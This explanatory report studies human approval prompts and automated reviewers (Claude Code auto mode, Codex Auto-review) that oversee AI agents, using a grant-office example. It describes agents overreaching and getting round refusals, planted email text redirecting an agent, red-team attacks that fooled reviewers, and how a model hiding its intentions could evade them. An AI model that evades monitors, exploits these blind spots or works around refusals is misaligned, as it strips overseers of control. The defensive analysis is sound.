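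Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. That preference makes sense for a programmer worried about losing files, but it is a poor guide for the grant office, where the agent could disclose someone's illness by combining two records it had only read.

Time pressure weakens these habits. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they shipped the code without reading any of it. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A product that adapted to an officer's clicks in the last week of a funding round could record rushed approvals as lasting preferences.

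Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the limit. Suppose an officer refuses to let the grant agent look up a fourth researcher's salary. The agent might then work out the salary from last year's budget, which it is allowed to read. This would comply with the refusal as the software enforces it, but probably not as the officer meant it.

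These findings are all self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the reported share of people who read carefully is probably too high. In the survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none.

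### One dangerous command in a long session

To test directly whether people notice a harmful action, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. The vendor recorded each tester's choice, and Anthropic ran its automated reviewer, the second model behind auto mode, on the same commands.

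The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the reviewer allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
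| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the reviewer and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers whose sessions ran to 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

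With more than a thousand testers, the sampling error is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6% runs from roughly 12% to 16%. The larger doubts are about the setting. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed. Developers whose own work was at stake would probably refuse more often. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

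The comparison with the reviewer is less reliable than the result for people. Anthropic published it while making auto mode the default in its own product, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous ones of the kind the reviewer is designed to block. The announcement also does not report how many harmless commands either side blocked in the experiment, and a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%.

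Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so manual approval may have been more common on riskier projects. In addition, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

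### Approving what nobody asked for

Yan tested a different kind of judgement, with people who work outside the software industry. Each of 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language, so participants did not have to interpret commands.

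One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance and passed on only those it considered doubtful. The third group began by writing four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The groups' results were:

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
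|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automated reviewer sent participants all seven overreach actions and only three necessary ones. People still approved 46% of the overreach they were shown, a problem that better detection would not have fixed for this group.

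The written rules gave weaker protection than Yan had expected because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, participants were prompted about 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so a person had just approved nine in ten of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

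A "never" rule would sometimes have been more sensible than the middle option, "ask". Both actions involving private data were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. However, participants could not know what would happen that day, and a rule covering all spending has to treat an airport taxi and a lounge pass alike.

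It is harder to explain why this group approved more of the prompts it saw. Selection could be part of the reason, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts, and those who did may have been more permissive. But selection cannot explain all of it. Even counting the overreach actions that "never" rules blocked, 60% of overreach actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% when every action needed approval. People who have written a rule may feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but the study cannot confirm this.

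Participants did not reliably keep to their own stated limits either. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them whether the assistant should ever do certain things unasked. Participants later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions that they themselves had ruled out, and they approved 24. Salerno and colleagues' respondents might likewise approve things they said they would never grant.

Some of these approvals were probably reasonable. Most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have liked the idea. An officer who approves a useful extra step extends the agent's delegated authority, and she may be entitled to do so. But excluding the airport call lowers the approval rates only to 32%, 40% and 61%, and nearly half of the participants in the rules group who saw the prompt let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling.

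The sample is small, and assignment to the three groups was only partly random. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 participants in the rules group separately, after the first wave, to enlarge the group. Among the 94 people in the first wave, who were all assigned at random, the gap between rules and approval of every action was wider, at 25 percentage points, so the late recruits did not create it. The difference between rules and automated review was less certain, and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The exercise took about 11 minutes and used no real money or messages.

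Rules about consequences also need software that can identify the consequences of each tool. Yan built a proxy in which a model reads each tool's name and description and labels what the tool can do, then compared its labels with those of three people. On 100 tools that the model had not seen, its full set of action labels matched theirs 69% of the time, and it identified the main action 90% of the time. In a simulation of "never" rules, these errors let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped, and wrongly blocked 4%. When the model labelled ten difficult tools repeatedly, five received different action labels across runs. These errors did not affect the participants, because Yan had labelled their actions by hand, but in real use the rules group would have had another source of failure. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to act as a security boundary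 by itself.

### Requests that look harmless

Some requests are harmful only because of what happened earlier. In the previous section, text planted in a partner's email led the grant agent to write a researcher's annual cost into the notes of the draft budget. An officer asked to approve the next email would see only a familiar partner and the usual attachment.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people catch more of these cases when the prompt tells them more. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user had asked an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent proposed to send a file that it had built from raw invoices. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts:

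| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

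Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence appeared to help further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could be chance (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two prompts. The volunteers were unpaid and the analysis was exploratory.

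Even with the full log, the median decision took less than 40 seconds, which would be a short delay for one email to a partner. More people would probably switch coding prompts off if they had to spend an extra 20 seconds on each of the 97% that users now approve.

### Mistakes in finished work

Checking a completed budget is harder than answering a prompt, because nobody tells the officer which line to look at. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this kind of review with 36 people who knew some Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and contained a silent defect, an error the check did not detect, in the other two. The instructions warned everyone that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

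Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had found the defect, so an officer's stated confidence would be a poor guide to whether a budget needs a second look.

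Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each review stopped. The 43 failures divide as follows:

| Where the review broke down | Failures |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Further checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
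| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the task required, so laziness explains few of these failures. Most of the unsuccessful checks could not have revealed the error. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

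The difficult part for participants was thinking of a test that would expose the defect. They did much better once they had that evidence. In 35 cases they produced a result that exposed the defect, and in 26 of those they fixed it. The other two successes came from reading and editing the code or from a more general check.

The equivalent in the grant office is the budget built on last year's salary scale. The budget could still pass if an officer confirmed that the columns add up, reread the funder's limits and asked the agent to check its own work. To find the mistake, she has to open the salary scale and check the year, which she will do only if it occurs to her that the agent might have used the wrong one.

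Beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that subject knowledge matters more than experience with agents. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding and fixing a defect takes time, so the extra minutes may be partly a result of success.

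People resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They did not check more often, but more of their checks addressed the requirements, and they understood the results better.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence at most, because the second figure comes from only six people and, overall, participants were no better at detecting silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

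Participants caught one defect 75% of the time and another 8% of the time, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

### Why the catch rates differ

These experiments seem to disagree about how good people are at catching an agent's mistakes:

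| Study and condition | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | A dangerous command | One per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A silent defect in finished code | Two of six tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | An unsafe request | Six of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | An action outside the task | Seven of 18 | 60% |
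| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | An unsafe request | Six of 12 | 76% |

The studies differ in several ways at once, so it isn't possible to calculate how much each difference contributes to the results. They also count different things, since Yan's participants only had to refuse, while those in the silent-defect study had to find the error and repair it.

Some of the variation comes from what people could see. When Hossain and colleagues changed only the prompt, the share caught rose from 45% to 76%. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of consequences, whereas Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do.

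Attention probably matters as much. Participants in Yan's and Hossain's studies only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to code and the prompts interrupted them. A grants officer with a deadline is in much the same position as the testers.

The gap is likely to widen further when harmful requests are rare. People have a reason to keep reading if every second or third request is bad, but after approving 50 harmless commands they have learned that reading rarely reveals a problem. Offices will therefore probably fall short of the higher rates in the table. Suppose that one request in 100 is harmful and an officer matches Hossain's best group, refusing 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of harmless ones. In every 1,000 requests, she would stop about eight harmful ones and refuse about 140 harmless ones. Roughly 19 of every 20 refusals would be mistakes, and she or her colleagues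 would soon start approving more requests.

People seem to judge an agent's requests best when they are told what the action would do, know what they wanted, and have few enough requests to think about. The officer can judge whether a partner's new accountant should receive the draft, because she can ring the partner and ask. She can also see that a plan leaves out one of the six partners. But she is likely to miss one harmful command among 50, and she is also likely to miss a wrong salary scale in a budget that adds up unless something prompts her to open the scale.

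## Using a second model to review actions

An automated reviewer, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, checks each action an agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. It takes over the long series of mostly harmless requests that people review poorly. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked far more of the planted commands than the testers did.

### From request to decision

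Suppose the grant agent runs in auto mode and requests an email that would send the draft budget to a partner and, as the partner asked, to its new accountant. Anthropic's *permission modes*, the current documentation for Claude Code, sets out the order in which the harness handles such a request, and an engineering post from March 2026 explains the reviewer's part in it:

1. The harness applies any fixed "deny", "allow" or "ask" rule that covers the email.
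2. If no rule matches, the harness approves most read-only actions and most edits to files in the agent's working folder. An email is neither.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. If it allows the email, the harness sends it.
4. If the first stage flags the email, a second stage considers the same material again, this time with written reasoning. It checks the list of things to block, then the exceptions, then whether the officer authorised this action.
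5. If the second stage also blocks the email, the model receives the reason, usually just the name of the rule, and an instruction to look for a safer method instead of a way round the block. The agent might then email the partner alone.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the officer sees approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes once she approves the action in the prompt.

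In auto mode, the harness ignores "allow" rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code, because they would keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the reviewer. An organisation can also set a connector's tool to "ask", and requests to use that tool normally go straight to a person.

Nobody is available to prompt during the nightly mailbox check. In March, Anthropic wrote that an unattended run would end when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the agent instead skips the blocked action and keeps working, so in the morning the officer could find a job that looks finished but is missing a step.

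When Claude Code sends the review request itself, the reviewer receives the officer's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and a file of standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's prose, which might include an argument that the officer had already agreed, or tool results, which might contain planted text. In the example, the reviewer receives the accountant's address but not the partner's email. The officer never mentioned an accountant, so the reviewer has grounds to block the message, however persuasive the email was. But it cannot determine whether the agent got the address from a partner or made it up.

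When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's prose and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The reviewer's decisions therefore depend heavily on what the officer writes. If she types "don't send anything until I've checked it", the reviewer should block emails that the default rules would allow. But it rereads that instruction from the conversation at every check, so the limit can be lost when the harness condenses a long session. To clear a block, she has to name what makes the action risky, such as the new recipient, so "You can send emails" would not be enough.

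Work that the grant agent hands to a second agent needs an extra check. The second agent receives its task as if a user had typed it, so everything in the task looks authorised. Anthropic's system reviews the task before the handover, each action during the work, and the report at the end. If the system flags the report, the first agent still receives it with a warning attached.

The reviewer does not check the quality of the work. It would probably allow a budget built on last year's salary scale, because the officer asked for a draft budget. It also would not stop the agent from disclosing a researcher's illness in a reply to the officer, because it checks only tool calls and a reply is not one.

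### The reviewer in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature changes the reviewer without granting new permissions, because the agent stays in the same sandbox and the second model only answers requests that a person would otherwise answer.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions that fixed rules do not settle, except reading and edits in the working folder | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and connector calls that need approval |
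| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, tool calls, standing instructions | User's messages, agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
| What it does not receive | Agent's prose, tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
| Repeated blocks | Prompts return after three in a row or 20 in a session | The current turn stops after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |

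Codex's reviewer receives tool results, so it could find the partner's email and see where the accountant's address came from, but text planted in that email could also reach the reviewer. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees.

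An example of 10,000 actions illustrates how OpenAI uses the reviewer internally. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer method after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. Most of that reduction comes from the reviewer approving nearly every action, so its value depends on whether it denies the right ones.

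### Error rates and the tests behind them

A reviewer can err by missing a dangerous action or by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic's March post gives both rates, from three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
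| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the wrong blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for overreach and also the least certain, because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

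In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. In a grant office, a reviewer might treat "sort out the partner list" as consent to delete half the list.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the reviewer in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared those that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of all the attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

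Anthropic had already studied some of those attacks, so a separate set that it never saw provides better evidence. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of that set, the new miss rate would be 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 7.8%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

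Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic examples of overreach and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so the reviewer's agreement with them is weak evidence that an action was harmless.

The least favourable results come from a study outside the two companies, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts about running software systems. In each prompt the user's aim was clear, but the exact target, possible damage or level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went too far.

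Part of the problem was that the reviewer never received 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files in the project. When the agent lacked the usual command for a clean-up task, it often edited the underlying files instead, and in those tasks the miss rate was 92.9%. But among the 160 actions it did receive, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

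Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. They ran their test in April, before Anthropic announced the changes that followed Apollo's attacks, so the current miss rate may be lower. But vague requests are common in offices, and auto mode is unhelpful for these because it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

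### Why flagged sessions can mislead

Anthropic reported rates of unrequested serious harm of 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval. These rates apply only to sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

The comparison is fair only if the safety systems flag both kinds of session in the same way. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of them with serious harm, and the systems flagged all 12 in each. If they also flagged 178 harmless manual sessions and 488 harmless auto-mode sessions, the results would be:

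- manual approval: 12 / 190 = 6.3%
- auto mode: 12 / 500 = 2.4%

These invented numbers reproduce the published figures even though the two modes are equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the actions that auto mode blocks make harmless sessions look suspicious. The bias could also run the other way, and auto mode's true advantage would then be larger. To find out, Anthropic would need to grade a random sample of all sessions. The sample would have to be large because serious harm is rare.

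### When almost every action is harmless

Rarity also affects how much a block tells anyone. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous, and a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It stops nine of the ten dangerous actions. It also blocks about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one block in 100 is right. Better detection would hardly change this, but fewer wrong blocks would:

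| Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions blocked | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 9 | 400 | 2.2% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

A grant office that handles 200 applications a year, with 50 reviewed actions for each, would have 10,000 reviewed actions. At the rates in the first row, about 100 would be wrongly blocked and perhaps one correctly. It therefore makes sense to return each block to the agent, which can usually try something else, rather than add to the prompts an officer has to answer. But the one block that revealed a planted instruction would look like all the others, so staff might not investigate it.

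The number of actions a reviewer blocks is poor evidence that the reviewer is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. We can't tell whether it is without knowing how many of those blocks were correct.

The limit of twenty blocks has a similar weakness. If the reviewer blocks 1% of harmless actions, an agent that does nothing wrong would reach the limit after about 2,000 reviewed actions. The chance of three wrong blocks in a row would be one in a million if the errors were independent, but a reviewer that lacks one fact may block the same harmless step each time. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the organisation's systems.

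### Blind spots, hidden standards and unwritten rules

The agent and the reviewer may miss the same problems, particularly if one company trained both. Claude Code's default reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5, and if that is unavailable, the reviewer can be the same model as the agent. Both companies reply that the reviewer has a different job. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only decides whether one action should run. Anthropic's reviewer also never receives the agent's reasoning, so a mistake in that reasoning cannot mislead it.

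Claude had attempted all 52 of the real actions in Anthropic's test, so the 17% miss rate for those actions already includes any blind spots the two models share. That rate is about three times the rate for synthetic leaks. Shared blind spots would produce such a gap, but the two sets also differ in other ways. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer offers no dependable protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

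Another objection is that users cannot see or adjust the standard the reviewer applies, a complaint also made in Michael and Roesner's survey of commercial agents. Yan observes that the model makes any decisions that users have not specified. The companies have partly addressed this. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy, and organisations can replace a section of it. Claude Code can print its default rules, and administrators can add trusted services, exceptions and things the reviewer must never approve, but they cannot change the limits of three and twenty blocks. Grants officers also cannot tell from a published rule how the model will apply it to a particular email, and few will look up the rules.

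The reviewer also has no access to unwritten rules. A grant office might never contact a funder before the head of department has seen the draft, or might be in a dispute with one of its partners. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, warned that the reviewer may allow risky actions when it lacks context about the user's environment. Writing such things down should help, since extra context was the main improvement after Apollo's attacks. But staff tend to notice an unwritten rule only when someone breaks it, and the reviewer may still misjudge a written one. A rule that software can check, such as a ban on emailing the funder, belongs among the fixed rules that apply before the reviewer is involved.

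### How the default changed in 2026

Anthropic launched auto mode as an optional preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans a week later, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

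From version 2.1.283, Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, now including Enterprise, according to Anthropic's documentation and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The change had happened by 23 November, when Ganglani (2026) described it in a blog post, *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*. Anthropic has not given a date for the same change to Enterprise accounts in the other Claude apps.

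Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode, and any administrator can choose another default or turn auto mode off. A university that never chose a setting may have moved from manual approval to automated review when it updated the software. From version 2.1.302, however, unattended runs start in manual mode unless someone sets another mode, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval if no rule or program can approve it. After that update, a nightly mailbox check that used to send emails might stop sending them.

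## Deciding which actions need a person

Officers who have to review every request will soon approve them carelessly, but an automated reviewer will miss some of the most important ones. The grant office therefore has to choose a few decisions for its officers to make, and when in the agent's work to ask for them.

### Five points at which a person can step in

A person can set limits before the agent starts, approve its plan, watch it work, approve single actions, or review the result. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents at work. The developers described four of these five kinds of oversight. The researchers did not treat the fifth, approving single actions, as a separate kind.

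Some developers put a lot of work into limits, such as lists of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control either way, partly because they steered the agent with prompts instead of standing instructions. The grant office's permission table is a stronger limit because software enforces it, even at night when nobody is there.

The developers also drafted plans with their agents and split the work into pieces they could test separately. They did this early because a plan is easier to change than finished code. The hard part was knowing how much to specify, since agents often miss requirements that seem obvious to a person. For the grant agent, the plan is the best place to settle which researchers, partners and salary scale to use, because nearly everything else in the budget depends on those choices.

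Few developers watched their agents work. They mostly delegated small tasks that finished quickly, and noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. Some found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't work, so they stopped it and started again with a new prompt. For an office, having software stop runs that go on too long is more realistic than asking an officer to watch them.

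The developers discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other kind of oversight. One read every line of code that other systems would depend on, while another let the agent do as it liked with a prototype. They found unfamiliar code slow to check, and each correction meant reading it all again in case the agent had changed something else. To save time, they treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output, or trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. In the grant office, someone who took either of the first two shortcuts would miss the wrong salary scale. The plan could name this year's scale while the agent opened last year's, and the resulting budget would still add up.

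Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Watching may be more useful for the longer tasks that agents now take on.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the agent gets an action wrong with probability p, a reviewer catches a share d of those errors, an uncaught error costs L, and a review costs c. If catching an error prevents the whole loss, a review pays when:

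p × d × L > c

Suppose 0.5% of actions contain an error, each error loses £1,000, and each review costs £1 of an officer's time. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, a review saves £0.68 on average, which is less than it costs. If they catch 60%, as Yan's participants did when they had to approve every action, it saves £3. Reviews break even at a catch rate of 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, since neither experiment took place in a grant office and the other figures are invented.

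A fuller calculation would also include the cost of wrong refusals. If the officer refuses 10% of sound actions and each refusal costs £10 in delay, wrong refusals add about £1 to the cost of each review. The net benefit of the review with a 60% catch rate then falls from £2 to about £1.

Earlier checks reduce the value of later ones. If an automated reviewer stops nine in ten errors, the remaining error rate is 0.05%, and a person who catches 60% of the remaining errors saves only £0.30 per review. She may catch fewer than 60%, because errors that get past one reviewer are often hard for the next to catch. An office should therefore estimate a person's catch rate on the errors that reach her rather than on errors in general.

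The office will rarely know p with much confidence. To be 95% confident that the error rate for one kind of action is below 0.5%, it would need about 600 correct actions in a row, assuming the results are independent. Until then, it is safer to assume that errors are fairly common.

Some harms should not be weighed against time saved. If the agent drops a researcher from a budget, she could lose her job, and if it reveals her illness, saving time elsewhere does not make up for that. The people harmed are also usually not the people who save the time. The office should reserve these decisions for a person, or keep the agent away from them entirely, even if a review would not be worth the time according to the formula.

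### Sorting the grant agent's actions

The office can sort actions by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, whether it affects people outside the university, and how often the agent gets the action wrong. The office should block in advance any action the task never needs. If a mistake would stay inside the university and be easy to reverse, the agent can go ahead and an officer can check the result later. If a mistake would affect outsiders or be hard to reverse, an officer should first decide whether the agent may act. An officer should personally carry out any action that commits the university.

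The error rate then determines how closely to check. An office might review every budget in the first funding round, and in later rounds check only a random sample of the budget lines that have caused no problems.

Applied to the permission table from earlier, this gives:

| Action | Main reason | Where a person steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Read the call, templates, filed messages, cost rates, partner list and checking agent's report | The task needs them, and reading changes nothing | Limits set beforehand |
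| Read the cost of the three named researchers | Private, but the budget needs it | Approval of the plan, which names them |
| Read another researcher's cost | Private, and nobody can undo a disclosure | Approval of that action |
| File a new message under the application | It exposes the agent to more outside text | One batch a day |
| Draft a reply or work on copied files | Stays in the office and is easy to undo | Review if someone uses the result |
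| Edit the draft budget or send it to the checking agent | Reversible, but errors can look plausible | Review of the finished budget |
| Add or remove a named researcher | It could affect someone's job | Approval of that action |
| Reopen an accepted budget | It reverses an officer's decision | Approval of that action |
| Send the budget to the six partners | It reaches outsiders, and nobody can recall it | One approval for each version |
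| Send other wording or add a recipient | The standard email rule does not cover it | Approval of the full message |
| Fill in the funder's form and save it | Reversible until submission | Review of the completed form |
| Submit the application or give final budget approval | It commits the university | The officer does it herself |
| Delete or forward mail, edit original templates, or change other budgets | The task does not need it | Blocked beforehand |
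| Open contracts, leave records or bank details, or attach personnel files to an email | The task does not need it, and the data is private | Blocked beforehand |
| Give the checking agent salary records or email, use the network from the command line, or edit the partner list or permission rules | It would weaken the other limits | Blocked beforehand |

The main change from the permission table is that an officer now checks each version of the standard email to partners once, and the software sends that exact version to all six. Previously, the agent could send the email without approval, even if planted text had put a salary in the draft's notes.

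If the partners see two versions, an ordinary application needs five main decisions: the plan, each of the two versions, the finished budget, and submission. It also needs a short daily check of new messages. These decisions are far fewer than the dozens of tool calls in each application, and an officer can make most of them from what she already knows about the project.

### How published schemes divide the work

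Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and released version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revision added risk factors for complex systems and for agents from outside suppliers. It also suggested monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond, because very quick approvals can be a sign that people are approving actions without reading them.

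IMDA adapted its levels of human involvement from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent does more of the work at each successive level. IMDA's version has no separate level for the consultant, whom the agent asks for advice or preferences while it leads the work.

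The World Economic Forum's playbook sorts events within one deployment and calls for the deployer to keep a register of consequential events, meaning those with significant legal, financial, safety or similar effects. The register records why each event matters, whether it can be reversed, what check it needs, who approves it and where to escalate it.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Categories | What the organisation must decide |
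|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Human involvement in an agent's work | Person approves every action; shares the work and approves significant steps; approves critical steps; observes | Limits such as the payment size that needs approval |
| World Economic Forum | Events in one workflow | Permitted, conditional, prohibited | Its risk tiers and approval thresholds |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user's role | Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer | Which role suits which action |

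All three schemes treat an agent's autonomy as something a deployer can set separately from its abilities. IMDA and the Forum also call for stricter checks on irreversible actions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the schemes were independent. IMDA takes its distinction between access and autonomy from an earlier Forum report, and the Forum's playbook cites IMDA's framework.

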